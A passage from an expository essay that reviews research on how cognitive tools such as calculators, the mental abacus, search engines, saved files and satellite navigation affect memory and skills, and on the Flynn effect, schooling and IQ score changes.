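These experiments lasted an hour or two. To judge the effects of longer use, most people rely on meta-analyses, which convert the results of many studies to a common scale and average them. In the best known, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies, building on a method from Hembree's *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984). They found that average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching developed better paper-and-pencil skills than pupils who didn't. In grade 4, however, at about age nine or ten, sustained use appeared to hold average pupils back.

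*Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) updated this work with 53 studies from 1984 to June 2000, and separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not. When calculators were allowed in the test, pupils who had also used them in lessons did better at routine operations and problem solving, in all grades and at all levels of ability. This unsurprising result is mostly an effect with the tool.

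When the test did not allow calculators, pupils who had used them in lessons were still better at solving problems. Low-ability pupils of all ages and average high-school pupils had improved in routine operations. Calculators had neither helped nor hindered high-ability pupils or average pupils up to grade 8. Ellington's 2003 version, which covered 54 studies, reached similar conclusions and reported small gains when pupils could use calculators in the test.

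The classroom results can mostly be reconciled with the experiments. In the experiments a calculator replaced practice, but most pupils in ordinary lessons presumably still did some sums by hand. The gains among low-ability pupils are harder to explain, since these pupils should have had the most to lose. Neubauer concluded in a 1982 review that calculators did not help such pupils and that primary schools should not use them at all. Hembree and Dessart had found harm in grade 4, but Ellington's results for average pupils up to grade 8 show no such harm. The grade 4 result may have been a fluke, or Ellington's average over nine years of schooling may have hidden a real problem at one age.

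The underlying studies are old, and many are weak. Marilyn Suydam reviewed the first 24 in 1976 and, according to Ellington, found most of them badly designed, with few pupils and short periods of use. Other researchers introduced calculators together with new teaching materials, so nobody could tell which had helped. Ellington found too little data to reach a firm result on whether pupils kept their skills, and too little on transfer to analyse at all. The meta-analyses therefore provide little evidence about whether calculators do lasting good or harm.

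The pupils in these studies also had little in common with someone who has carried a phone since childhood. In 1976, only about a quarter of American classrooms had calculators. Researchers could repeat the short experiments today, but a long one would need a control group that went without calculators for years, and hardly anyone does that now.

Some projects went further and redesigned the lessons. Foxman and Duffin, in *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?*, describe an English project, begun in 1986, in which children could use calculators freely from the age of six and did not learn the standard written methods. The project's evaluator reported that many of the children met decimals and negative numbers earlier than usual and that their mental arithmetic developed alongside their calculator use. An Australian project got very similar results and, unlike the English one, compared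 its pupils with control groups. The teachers in both projects had volunteered and had a lot of support, so a school that just hands out calculators shouldn't expect the same results.

Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter either. In a 1991 survey, Switzerland and Korea did well in mathematics and had introduced calculators late, while England and the United States allowed them freely and scored low in number. But France and the Soviet Union also did well without banning them. English number scores were already low in 1981, before most schools had calculators, and fell further as calculators spread during the 1980s. Within England, however, higher scorers tended to have more experience with calculators, perhaps because their families were richer. Falling numerical scores in Norway are also hard to interpret, because much besides calculators changed over the period.

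The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* recommends that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day, and that secondary pupils have them more often so that they learn to decide when they need one. It also recommends that all pupils know their number facts. This advice fits the experiments fairly well.

### Noticing a wrong answer

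People who use a calculator still have to notice when a result can't be right. Calculators almost never err, but people mistype numbers and choose the wrong operation. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) simulated such mistakes with an on-screen calculator that gave wrong answers to certain problems.

The students thought they were trying out a tutoring program. One problem asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994, and another asked for the cost of one credit hour when 12 cost $6,766. In the first study, the calculator gave the grandmother's age as 60, about 15% above the correct answer of 52. In the second and third studies, it added 120% and gave her age as 114. Half the students in those two studies saw these problems as stories, and half saw only the numbers. In the third study, students who did well could also win a gift card.

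LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious if they entered the correct answer instead of the one displayed, or typed the whole calculation in again. Almost no students with a working calculator rechecked anything. For each problem, the table gives the number of suspicious students among those who had used the faulty calculator on it.

| Problem | 15% too high | 120% too high | 120% too high, with prizes |
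|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother's age | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| Cost per credit hour | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |

The later studies also included answers that break a basic rule. When the calculator gave a negative answer to −9 × −7, 58% of users in the second study and 39% in the third showed suspicion. When it gave 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9, which has to be less than 1, the figures were 26% and 38%.

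Students with better number skills used the calculator about as often as the others but were more likely to catch its errors. Presenting the problem as a story also helped students catch the larger errors, probably because 114 looks more obviously wrong as a grandmother's age than as a number on its own. Neither a four-second wait for each answer nor the offer of a prize made a detectable difference, although students offered a prize scored higher on the other mathematics questions.

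The studies do not show that calculators made these students careless, because they did not compare heavy users with light ones or ask anyone to check sums done by hand. Some students may have doubted the display but accepted it. Trusting a device that has always been right is also sensible. Still, many of these students did not check even when a rough estimate would have been enough, and researchers who study over-reliance on AI worry about much the same thing.

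A calculator doesn't help someone who doesn't know which calculation to enter. LaCour and colleagues also asked students to simplify −5.25², where the convention is to square the number first and then apply the minus sign. Only 7 of 120 students in the second study got it right. Most students squared 5.25 correctly but gave a positive answer. The review *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students* describes a study in which students with calculators made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. Two similar studies found little or no difference, so calculators may not cause conceptual errors, but they don't prevent them either.

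### The imagined abacus

The Japanese abacus, or soroban, has a column for each digit. Every column has four lower beads worth one each and an upper bead worth five. A user adding 4 to 3 has already pushed up three lower beads, so only one is left. They instead bring down the upper bead, which adds 5, and take away one lower bead, which leaves 7. Learners practise moves like this until they become automatic, then start making them on an imagined abacus. This technique is called mental abacus, and ten-year-olds trained in it have won international calculating competitions.

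In *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012), Frank and Barner studied how a group of children in India calculate with a mental abacus. If the children really pictured an abacus, they should be limited by visual memory, which holds only three or four objects at once. They did have trouble with sums that needed more than about three columns, but extra beads within a column made no difference. This suggests that they stored each column as a single object.

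Frank and Barner also had people calculate while repeating a recorded story aloud. This disrupted untrained adults, who mostly do sums in words, but had relatively little effect on practised abacus users. Moving their fingers interfered more with the abacus users' calculations than repeating the story did, presumably because they had learned the method with their hands. The effect of the training was therefore quite specific. These children had learned to calculate using visual memory and movement instead of words, but they were no faster than untrained adults at counting the beads in a picture of an abacus.

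People who become expert at the mental abacus may have had unusually good visual memories to begin with. To isolate the effect of training, Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016) ran a three-year trial at a school for low-income families in Vadodara, India (*Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*). They randomly assigned 204 children, aged five to seven, to three hours a week of either abacus lessons or additional standard mathematics. This is a demanding comparison because the control group spent just as long on arithmetic and its textbooks included drills in mental calculation.

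After three years, the abacus group scored 0.60 standard deviations higher than the control group on a test of arithmetic, so the average abacus pupil did better than roughly 73% of the control group. The gap was 0.24 standard deviations on a standard calculation test and 0.28 on a test of place value, such as knowing that 436 is 6 + 400 + 30. The children had no abacus during these tests, so the differences come from having learned to use one.

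The gains did not go much beyond arithmetic. The differences in spatial working memory (0.05), mentally rotating shapes (−0.06) and a test of abstract reasoning (−0.14) were too small to distinguish from zero. The abacus group did somewhat better in verbal working memory (0.26), but the margin of error also included zero. The group's working memory had grown faster than the control group's in the first year, before the children started imagining the abacus, but most of that lead was gone by the end.

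Children who began with more spatial working memory gained the most from the abacus lessons, while those who began with less did about as well as the control group. Barner and colleagues conclude that the training uses abilities children already have and does not enlarge them, which agrees with what Cash and colleagues infer from research on cognitive training. The children had more than 100 hours of abacus lessons over the three years, at first mainly on the physical abacus and later with more emphasis on the imagined one.

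Despite random assignment, the abacus group happened to be better at arithmetic before lessons began. Barner and colleagues therefore compared how much each group improved. The abacus group still improved more in arithmetic and on the standard calculation test, but the researchers advise caution about the size of the gain until somebody repeats the study. Members of the same team later ran a one-year trial in the first and second grades of an American school and found no advantage in arithmetic. Only 21% of the first graders could reliably read a multi-digit number off an abacus by the end, so the children may not have learned enough to benefit. Again, the training did not improve spatial working memory or reasoning. Some smaller studies have reported gains in working memory, but their results are inconsistent. In one, adults who had trained for 20 days did better than a control group at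 repeating digits but not letters, which suggests practice with numbers rather than a larger memory.

### Complementary and competitive artefacts

David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, divides cognitive tools into two kinds in an essay for the magazine Nautilus. He calls a tool complementary if people can eventually put it aside and use a mental version, as with the abacus. A competitive tool improves performance while people have it, but without it "we are no better than when we started". He puts mechanical calculators, satellite navigation and machine learning systems in this second group, and worries that they are displacing complementary tools.

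The abacus fits Krakauer's description, but only for arithmetic and only after long training. He also says that expert users of slide rules can do without them, but Salomon and colleagues gave the slide rule as an example of a tool that may leave no residue. Krakauer offers no experiments on slide rules, so it is hard to know whether they are more like the abacus or the calculator in this respect.

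The calculator fits his description less well than he suggests. In Ellington's meta-analysis, some pupils who had used calculators in lessons became better at arithmetic without them. In Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz's experiment, some children used a calculator to get the answers, while others worked out each answer first and then used the calculator to check it immediately. Checking was better for the weaker children. The same device can be complementary or competitive, depending on whether a person uses it after or before thinking through the problem.

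The phrase "no better than when we started" also compares people with their earlier selves, not with a control group. So a tool would not count as competitive if its users improved slightly but less than they would have without it, although Krakauer is worried about just this sort of tool.

John Danaher, a philosopher and legal scholar writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, tries to make the distinction more precise. An abacus user sees every step of the procedure and can learn to carry it out mentally, while a calculator user doesn't see the steps. This is plausible and fits the letter experiment, in which people practising with the calculator became faster mainly at pressing keys. But Danaher doubts that all tools fall into these two kinds. He thinks much better with a notepad and pen than without, and no amount of practice would let him replace them with imaginary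 ones. Yet they don't do his thinking for him, so they are not competitive either. He suggests a spectrum, from tools that improve people's own abilities to tools that replace them.

Danaher's other objection comes from Donald Norman, the design researcher who introduced the term "cognitive artifacts". Norman argued that a tool changes what its user has to do, so asking only whether it strengthens or weakens an existing ability is misleading. Someone with a to-do list no longer has to remember each errand, but does have to write the list, keep it somewhere and look at it. A person with a calculator does less multiplying, but has to choose the right operation and judge whether the answer is plausible. These skills need their own practice, which a pupil won't get merely by copying the calculator's answers.

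## Search engines, navigation aids and memory

Search engines and saved files reduce how much people have to remember, much as calculators reduce how much they have to work out. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in *Science* on how this affects memory. They drew on Wegner's idea of transactive memory, the way couples and colleagues divide up what they need to know. If one partner always remembers the birthdays, for example, the other can forget them. Sparrow and colleagues suggested that people had come to rely on the internet in the same way. Psychologists now use the term "Google effect" for the tendency to forget what one expects to be able to look up.

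### The Google effect and its replications

In an experiment by Sparrow and colleagues, Harvard students answered easy or hard trivia questions and then pressed a key to show whether each word they saw was red or blue. People respond more slowly when a word's meaning catches their attention. The students were slower with words like "Google" than with words like "Target", especially after hard questions. The researchers concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet.

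The other three experiments tested memory. Students typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, including the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Some believed the computer would save the statements and others believed it would erase them. Those who expected erasure later recalled more, whether or not the researchers had asked them to remember. In the next experiment, students read after each statement that the computer had saved or erased it. They recognised the erased statements best, but were better at remembering what the computer had done with the saved ones.

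In the last experiment, the computer saved each statement in one of six folders with generic names such as FACTS or DATA. Students named the right folder for 49% of the statements but recalled only 23% of the statements themselves. This is weak evidence that people remember where to find a fact better than they remember the fact, because the comparison favors memory for folders. The researchers reminded students of a statement before asking for its folder, but students had to recall the statements without a reminder. Anyone who remembered the six folder names would also guess the right one about one time in six.

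Nobody in these experiments used a search engine, as The Hechinger Report points out. The experiments show what happens when people expect to keep a file, but people may not treat the whole internet the same way.

Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including this paper's experiment with the coloured words. That replication failed. According to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, the first round of data showed a difference in the original direction that could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.26). A second round brought the total to 234 participants, but the result was no more convincing (p = 0.45).

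Sparrow objected to how the team ran the experiment. Participants in the original had to hold a new six-digit number in memory for each word, but in the replication they got one number for a whole block. The replication also showed each word several times and used computer terms chosen in 2006. Camerer's team had asked the original authors for their materials beforehand but received none.

A later study in Berlin, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a Google Stroop*, dealt with these objections by using up-to-date German words, showing each only once and giving a new number every time. After hard questions, the 89 people in the main analysis took 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to other words. After easy questions, they took 901 and 830. Internet words therefore slowed them down only after easy questions, the reverse of the prediction.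 The results were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

The Berlin study also raises doubts about the original result. The 2011 paper is unclear about whether 46 or 69 students took part, and it doesn't explain why its main analysis used only four of the words. Each student saw each of those words only once after each set of questions, so the measurements were very noisy.

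Neither replication tested whether people recall less of what they expect to be able to look up. Schooler and Storm (2021) did, and found the effect only when participants had first gone through a practice phase showing that the computer saved their work. This is sensible behaviour, since there is no point in relying on a file that may not be there, but it makes the effect less automatic than its name suggests. The security company Kaspersky Lab has called the effect "digital amnesia", and McGill University's *Digital amnesia has been exaggerated* describes that label as a case of inventing a problem to sell the solution.

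The only meta-analysis of the Google effect leaves its size uncertain. In *Google effects on memory*, Gong and Yang (2024) combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles and described the average effect as moderate. The effect averaged 0.39 standard deviations for measures of behaviour, 0.73 for mental load and 0.91 for people's confidence in their own minds. For direct measures of cognition it averaged 0.56, with a margin of error that included zero.

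These averages combine very different studies. One article compares reading on screen with reading on paper, and another examines teenagers with problematic internet use. Individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38, and an effect of 4.38 would mean the two groups hardly overlapped, which is rare in psychology. Gong and Yang also conclude that the effect is stronger on phones and weaker in people who know more, but they tested neither as a moderator.

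### What offloading does to memory

Researchers have studied offloading more carefully with notes, lists and reminders than with search engines. In *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance*, Burnett and Richmond (2025) ran two meta-analyses of this work, one on average scores and one on how widely scores vary. Offloading helped people more when the experimenter required it than when they could choose, possibly because people given the choice often trust their memories too much or don't want to make the effort of writing things down.

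Offloading also brought people's scores closer together. The gap narrowed more in adults than in children, and more for remembering to do something later than for remembering things from the past. If everyone has a list, a person with a poor memory can do almost as well as a person with a good memory. Both results describe how people perform while using a tool.

Other studies have tested people after taking the aid away. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, people copied a pattern from a window that they could open whenever they liked. The window opened at once for some people and after a delay for others. The first group looked more often (3.6 times per pattern, against 2.3) and finished sooner (49 seconds, against 55), with about as few errors. On a later test of which items they had seen, the first group scored 10.55 and the second 10.93. The loss is real but small, and many people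 would accept it to finish six seconds sooner.

People generally seem to manage their memories this way. *Shifting reliance between the internal and external world* (2024), a meta-analysis of 28 experiments, found that people hold more in mind when looking something up takes more effort. But people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory from the start, according to the review *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading* (2025).

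### Saving one list to learn the next

If people stop trying to remember a saved file, they may have more attention left for something else. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone tested this in a paper published in 2015. An earlier manuscript, Stone and Storm's *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, describes the first experiment. Twenty students studied a list of ten words for 20 seconds, then either saved the file or closed it without saving. They studied a second list, counted backwards to keep from rehearsing, and tried to recall that list. They then took a test on the first list, which they could look at again beforehand if they had saved it.

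Students recalled 43% of the second list when they had saved the first, and 33% when they had not. Someone who has to remember the first list keeps going over it while studying the second, and its words then interfere with recall of the new ones, an effect psychologists call proactive interference. Saving the first list lets a person stop thinking about it for a while. Consistent with this explanation, further experiments found that the benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable or when the first list was too short to cause much interference.

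The effect also occurs without computers. In *Saving-enhanced memory in the real world*, Flusberg and Ramos (2018) gave 50 students printed lists and had them either save the first list in a folder or shred it. The students recalled 3.89 words from the second list after saving the first and 3.29 after shredding it. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations, smaller than the 0.72 to 0.93 that Storm and Stone found. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) replicated the effect in three more experiments, one of which also found that people remembered less of the verbal material they had saved.

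Offloading can therefore shift what people remember as well as reduce how much they remember. A person who forgets a saved list but learns a new one has lost nothing, as long as the file is still there when they need it. It is unclear how often everyday offloading leads people to learn something else instead.

Taking screenshots seems to do very little to free up memory for new material. *Digital amnesia* (Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with 892 students. In one, some students took screenshots of 16 artworks while others only looked at them, and then everyone looked at 16 more. In a later test, students picked each artwork out from two similar ones. Those who had taken screenshots recognised 56% of the first set, compared with 74% for those who had only looked. On the second set the two groups scored 69% and 71%, so taking screenshots considerably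 worsened memory for the first set without detectably improving memory for the second.

In a further experiment with simple drawings, students who had taken screenshots of the first set did recall slightly more of the second (19% against 16%), but only when the researchers gave credit for items listed under the wrong set. Most of these students did not know there would be a memory test, so unlike Storm and Stone's students, they had no reason to think about what to remember and what to leave to the phone. The benefit may depend on people deciding to stop trying to remember one thing and then turning to the next, which few people have in mind when they take a screenshot.

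### Practice with reminders

None of these studies shows whether offloading makes people worse at remembering in general, because people can forget a particular list without having a weaker memory. *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* (Setionago, 2026) describes an experiment by Craig Fellers and Storm that comes closer to testing this. Students worked on a word task while remembering to do two other things, such as pressing the space bar when they saw a word with three syllables. One group had a prominent reminder for one of them, and the other group had no reminder. Then everyone repeated the task without reminders.

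With the reminder on screen, students almost never forgot what it told them to do. They did no better at what they still had to remember themselves, so here too offloading freed no measurable mental capacity. After the reminders were removed, these students remembered less often than students who had never had them. The researchers found this with 108 students and again with 280 students on a different version of the task.

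The reminder group missed practice that the control group got, as people do when calculators replace practice at sums. The loss appeared on one specific task in a single short study, so it doesn't show that someone who uses a calendar for ten years will become forgetful.

### Feeling knowledgeable after a search

Thamus also predicted that readers would seem to know things they didn't, and the evidence for this is rather stronger than for his prediction about memory. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published nine experiments on it in 2015. In the basic version, some people looked up explanations online, such as how a zip works, and others answered the same questions without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated subjects, such as the weather or American history. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

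Fisher and colleagues checked in several ways whether people were rating their own minds. They showed participants pictures of brains with different amounts of activity and asked which one would resemble theirs while they were explaining something. People who had searched chose more active brains. Their confidence rose even when the search found nothing useful, but not for questions about their own lives, which no search engine could answer.

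The people without the internet may have lost confidence because they struggled with the first questions, which would explain the difference even if searching had not inflated anyone's ratings. Emmaline Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh (2023) replicated the effect in four experiments with a better control group, which read the same explanations without searching for them. Nobody in that group had just failed to answer questions, but people who had searched still rated their ability to explain more highly.

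Adrian Ward reported a similar result in 2021. People who had answered general knowledge questions with Google predicted that they would do better on a later test without it. When Ward slowed the search results down, the effect disappeared, probably because an answer that arrives almost instantly feels much like one's own memory, while a delay reminds people that it comes from an outside source.

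Internet access can also make people feel less knowledgeable. Amanda Ferguson, David McLean and Evan Risko (2015) asked general knowledge questions and let some participants look up any answer they said they didn't know. These participants were less willing to volunteer an answer from memory and felt that they knew less. This is compatible with the finding that internet access makes people feel more knowledgeable, because Ferguson and colleagues asked for a judgement before any search and the other researchers asked afterwards. But it does mean that having the internet at hand does not always make people overconfident.

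Ratings of this kind also don't measure how well people could have explained anything. Fisher, Smiley and Grillo (2022) compared confidence with learning by having participants study for a quiz, either by searching for information or by receiving it directly. Other researchers have since extended this comparison to AI summaries. Participants who had searched scored lower on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material. This is the most worrying of these results, since people who think they have learned something have little reason to go back and study it.

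Storm, summarising his group's research, says that using the internet to find one piece of information can also make people more inclined to use it for others. If so, people will get less practice at recalling even what they know. The experiments measured this tendency within a session, and nobody knows how much it adds up over years.

### Satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is a better test of long-term effects because many drivers have used it for more than a decade, while others hardly use it. Spatial memory is also a more basic ability than long division, since people rely on it for much more than driving.

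In the short term, people learn less about a place when a device guides them through it. Toru Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had 66 people walk routes in a Japanese city with a satellite navigation device, with a paper map, or after an experimenter had shown them the way. Device users later drew less accurate sketch maps and made larger errors when pointing back to their starting point than people who had been shown the way. Amir-Homayoun Javadi and colleagues (2017) scanned 24 people as they navigated a film simulation of Soho in London. Activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, rose when people entered a new street and had to work out where to go, but not when they were following instructions.

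These results concern one journey. A driver who follows instructions may not learn that route but may still be able to learn the next one unaided. To find out whether the ability to learn routes weakens, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers on navigating virtual environments without help. Those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives had worse spatial memory.

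This correlation could reflect reverse causation. People who get lost easily have more reason to buy a navigation device and leave it on, so a correlation like this would appear even if the device did no harm. Dahmani and Bohbot asked participants about their sense of direction and found that the heavier users did not think theirs was poor. This is weak evidence against reverse causation, because people can misjudge their sense of direction, and those who have always had a device may never have had to test it.

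Dahmani and Bohbot also retested 13 of the drivers three years later. Spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime. A follow-up is better evidence than a single test, but one or two unusual people can create a correlation in a group of 13. Someone whose memory had begun to fail for other reasons would also probably have started to use the device more. The result therefore justifies little more than a larger study.

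The best longitudinal evidence on navigation comes from trainee London taxi drivers, who must memorise some 25,000 streets to qualify instead of offloading the task to a navigation aid. This usually takes three or four years. Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire (2011) scanned 79 trainees at the start of training, along with 31 similar men who were not training, and found no differences between the groups in brain structure or memory. When they scanned the men again, the back part of the hippocampus had grown in the 39 trainees who had qualified, but not in the 20 returning trainees who had failed to qualify or in the control group.

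The men who qualified had trained for many more hours than the others, and may also have differed from them in some way that the first tests missed. Even so, this is good evidence that years of demanding navigation can change an adult's brain. The effect was specific, like that of the mental abacus. The new taxi drivers had become better at judging where London landmarks lay in relation to each other, but did worse than the control group at redrawing a complicated figure from memory.

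This result does not show that using satellite navigation shrinks a driver's hippocampus. An ordinary driver without a device mostly repeats a few familiar routes, which is very different from learning the whole of London. To measure the device's effect, researchers would have to pay some drivers to do without it for a year or two and compare them with drivers who kept it. No published study has done this, although it would be cheaper and easier than keeping calculators away from children.

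In a randomised trial, Karin Slegers and colleagues (2009) taught older people who had never used the internet how to use it and followed them for a year. Gong and Yang report that the trial found no evidence of any effect on cognitive abilities. The participants had spent a lifetime remembering things without a search engine, so the result may not apply to children who have always had one. Nobody has followed such children into adulthood with a control group.

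Most of the other experiments lasted about an hour and tested memory for trivia, word lists or pictures. Participants were never asked to find the flaw in an argument or decide what a set of evidence supports. Someone who remembers fewer facts may reason worse, because it is hard to notice that a claim conflicts with a forgotten fact. Or they may reason better, if they use the attention they have saved to think about the problem. We cannot tell from the studies of search engines and saved files which happens more often.

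## What rising and falling intelligence test scores show

Intelligence tests provide a much longer record than the experiments on search engines and saved files, because psychologists have given the tests to large groups for more than a century. People take them without notes, calculators or phones, so the scores measure unaided performance. Average scores rose a great deal over that century but have since fallen in some countries. Researchers have proposed many causes for both changes, including new technology.

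### A century of rising scores

Publishers of intelligence tests set the average score of a representative group at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. They rescale the scores whenever they revise a test, which hides any change in how well people perform. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, found such a change by comparing the scores of people who had taken both an old and a new version of a test. They scored higher on the old one because its average came from an earlier group that had done less well. Flynn calculated that American scores had risen by about 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Psychologists call this rise across generations the Flynn effect. They can also detect it by giving the same test to successive generations.

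*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost 4 million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Scores on broad tests, which average many kinds of task, rose by 2.8 points a decade. The largest gain, 4.1 points a decade, was in fluid reasoning, which requires almost no prior knowledge (for example, finding the next number in a series). Scores on spatial tasks, such as recognising a cube from another angle, rose by 3.0 points a decade. The smallest gain, 2.1 points a decade, was in crystallised intelligence, which covers vocabulary and general knowledge.

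Scores rose by 2.8 points a decade, or about 29 points from 1909 to 2013. Taken literally, this means an average person from 1909 would score about 71 on a test from 2013, close to the usual cut-off for diagnosing an intellectual disability. It is hard to read the letters or newspapers of that time and believe that half the population was near or below that cut-off. The tests must be measuring something narrower than what most people mean by intelligence, or something whose connection with intelligence has changed.

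The rise was also uneven. Scores on broad tests went up about 0.72 points a year between the world wars, but only 0.21 points a year during the Second World War. Gains have slowed since the 1980s. Crystallised scores rose 0.04 points a year between 1987 and 2011, and fluid scores rose 0.22 points a year after 1985, about half their earlier rate.

### Flynn's explanation and its rivals

Flynn thought that modern life had taught people to use their minds differently. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2007), he discussed a typical test question that asks what dogs and rabbits have in common. An American in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals, but someone who mainly cared about what animals are good for would have thought that too trivial to mention. Flynn argued that schools and modern jobs had accustomed people to classifying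 things and reasoning about hypothetical cases and abstract symbols. He called this putting on "scientific spectacles".

He drew on Luria's interviews in Uzbekistan, where villagers declined to reason about places they had never seen. His account also fits Scribner and Cole's finding that schooling, but not literacy in the Vai script, was associated with better performance on sorting and verbal reasoning.

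Flynn's explanation predicts the largest gains on tasks that are furthest from practical life. One of these is the matrix test, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing one. Matrix tests measure fluid reasoning, where scores did rise most. But children who have not yet started school also score higher than earlier generations did. Parents who had more schooling may have talked and played with them differently, though the test scores cannot show whether they did.

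Better nutrition and health could also have raised scores. Pietschnig and Voracek suggest that hunger and stress may explain the slowdown during the Second World War, although they did not test this. In Denmark, the gains from the 1950s to the 1980s were largest among low scorers, according to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*. This could be because food and medical care improved most for the poorest families, or because schools began to do more for weaker pupils.

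Familiarity with tests explains some of the rise. People may have learned to work faster and to guess when they don't know an answer. Researchers who have adjusted for these habits still find substantial gains. Another proposed cause is that people increasingly had children with partners from farther away, which can reduce harm from inbreeding. Even under ideal conditions, this could account for only about 3 points in 50 years.

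Causes can also reinforce each other. If better schooling makes some people slightly sharper, their colleagues and friends have more demanding conversations and jobs, which may raise their scores too. William Dickens and Flynn called this a social multiplier, and it could turn a small initial improvement into a large one. Pietschnig and Voracek think that multipliers and economic growth explain why some kinds of score rose more than others. For the overall rise, they favour changes in the pace of life, meaning that people in safer and healthier surroundings mature later and have fewer children. They reached these conclusions by checking which theories predicted the pattern of gains. This method can rule out some theories, but several causes could produce much the same pattern.

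### What a year of school adds

Schooling is the easiest part of Flynn's account to test. People who do well on intelligence tests tend to stay in education longer, so a simple correlation would exaggerate the effect of schooling on scores. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that had dealt with this problem in one of three ways.

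| Whom the studies compared | Points gained per extra year | Average age when tested |
|---|---|---|
| People with the same earlier test score but different amounts of later education | 1.2 | 63 |
| People who left school before and after a change in the law on compulsory schooling | 2.1 | 48 |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 | 10 |

Changes in schooling laws come closest to an experiment. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study of this reform that used the scores of more than 100,000 men from their military service examination at about age 19. Each extra year of school raised scores by an average of 3.7 points. The timing of the reform had little to do with pupils'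 ability, so the difference is hard to explain unless schooling raised scores.

The other two estimates are less reliable as measures of lasting change. No study had followed the children in the bottom row into adulthood, and many of their tests covered reading, arithmetic or science, which schools teach directly. An extra year was worth 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the rest. The estimate of 1.2 points relies on an early test to identify people who started out equally able. Luck affects the score on any single test, so some of the people who went on to university were probably more able to begin with than their early scores suggested. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that the apparent benefit of higher education shrinks once researchers allow for this, and questions whether there is any benefit at all.

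The gains from extra compulsory schooling seem to last. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no sign that they were smaller in people tested around age 70 than in those tested at 18. But in the studies that relied on an early test, the gain fell from 2.2 points per extra year of schooling at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83. Both results show a lasting change from schooling, and no one has shown the same for calculators or search engines.

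More schooling probably explains only part of the Flynn effect. If people at the end of the century had six more years of education than people at the start, then at 1.2 to 2.1 points a year, the extra schooling would add about 7 to 12 of the 29 points. This estimate assumes that the sixth extra year adds as much as the first, which Ritchie and Tucker-Drob say nobody has tested rigorously. It also leaves out changes in what schools teach.

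Researchers disagree about how schooling raises scores. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that pupils learn strategies and test-taking skills that help them with unfamiliar problems, and that lessons may demand more memory and reasoning than most jobs would, which might strengthen basic abilities. Most of the studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined analysed one test at a time, so their results could not distinguish between these explanations. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* compared the two explanations using data from 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and ten different tests at about 70. Those with more education had improved on particular tests, and a rise in general ability did not account for the pattern.

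### Brothers in Norway

Norway has given almost all its young men the same kind of test at conscription for decades, which makes it one of the best places to study the rise and fall in scores. Average scores rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989, according to Reason magazine.

Some researchers had blamed such declines on people with low scores having more children. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this idea in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) by comparing brothers. Because full brothers have the same parents, a younger brother is no more likely than an older one to inherit genes that lower his score. If scores fell because low-scoring families had more children, the decline should not appear between brothers born ten years apart.

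Scores rose and fell among brothers as they did in the population, and Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, recovered the whole trend from differences within families. They acknowledge that a simpler method showed a considerably smaller decline among brothers than between families. The gap closed when they allowed for changes in how younger brothers compare with older ones, for the tendency of very high or low scorers to have more average brothers, and for missing scores. Towards the end of the period more men had no score, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the true decline was larger than it had seemed.

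The comparison rules out any cause that affects all the children in a family equally, which includes most genetic explanations. The cause must be something that changed over time and affected younger brothers more than older ones, such as a new curriculum or pastime. Bratsberg and Rogeberg say they cannot tell from their data which it was.

### When the same score means something else

The brothers' scores also don't show what kind of thinking had changed. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise these correlations with a single statistical factor called general intelligence, or *g*. A test's loading on *g* measures how strongly its scores correlate with *g*. If the loading is 0.7, a person one standard deviation higher in *g* will on average score 0.7 standard deviations higher on the test.

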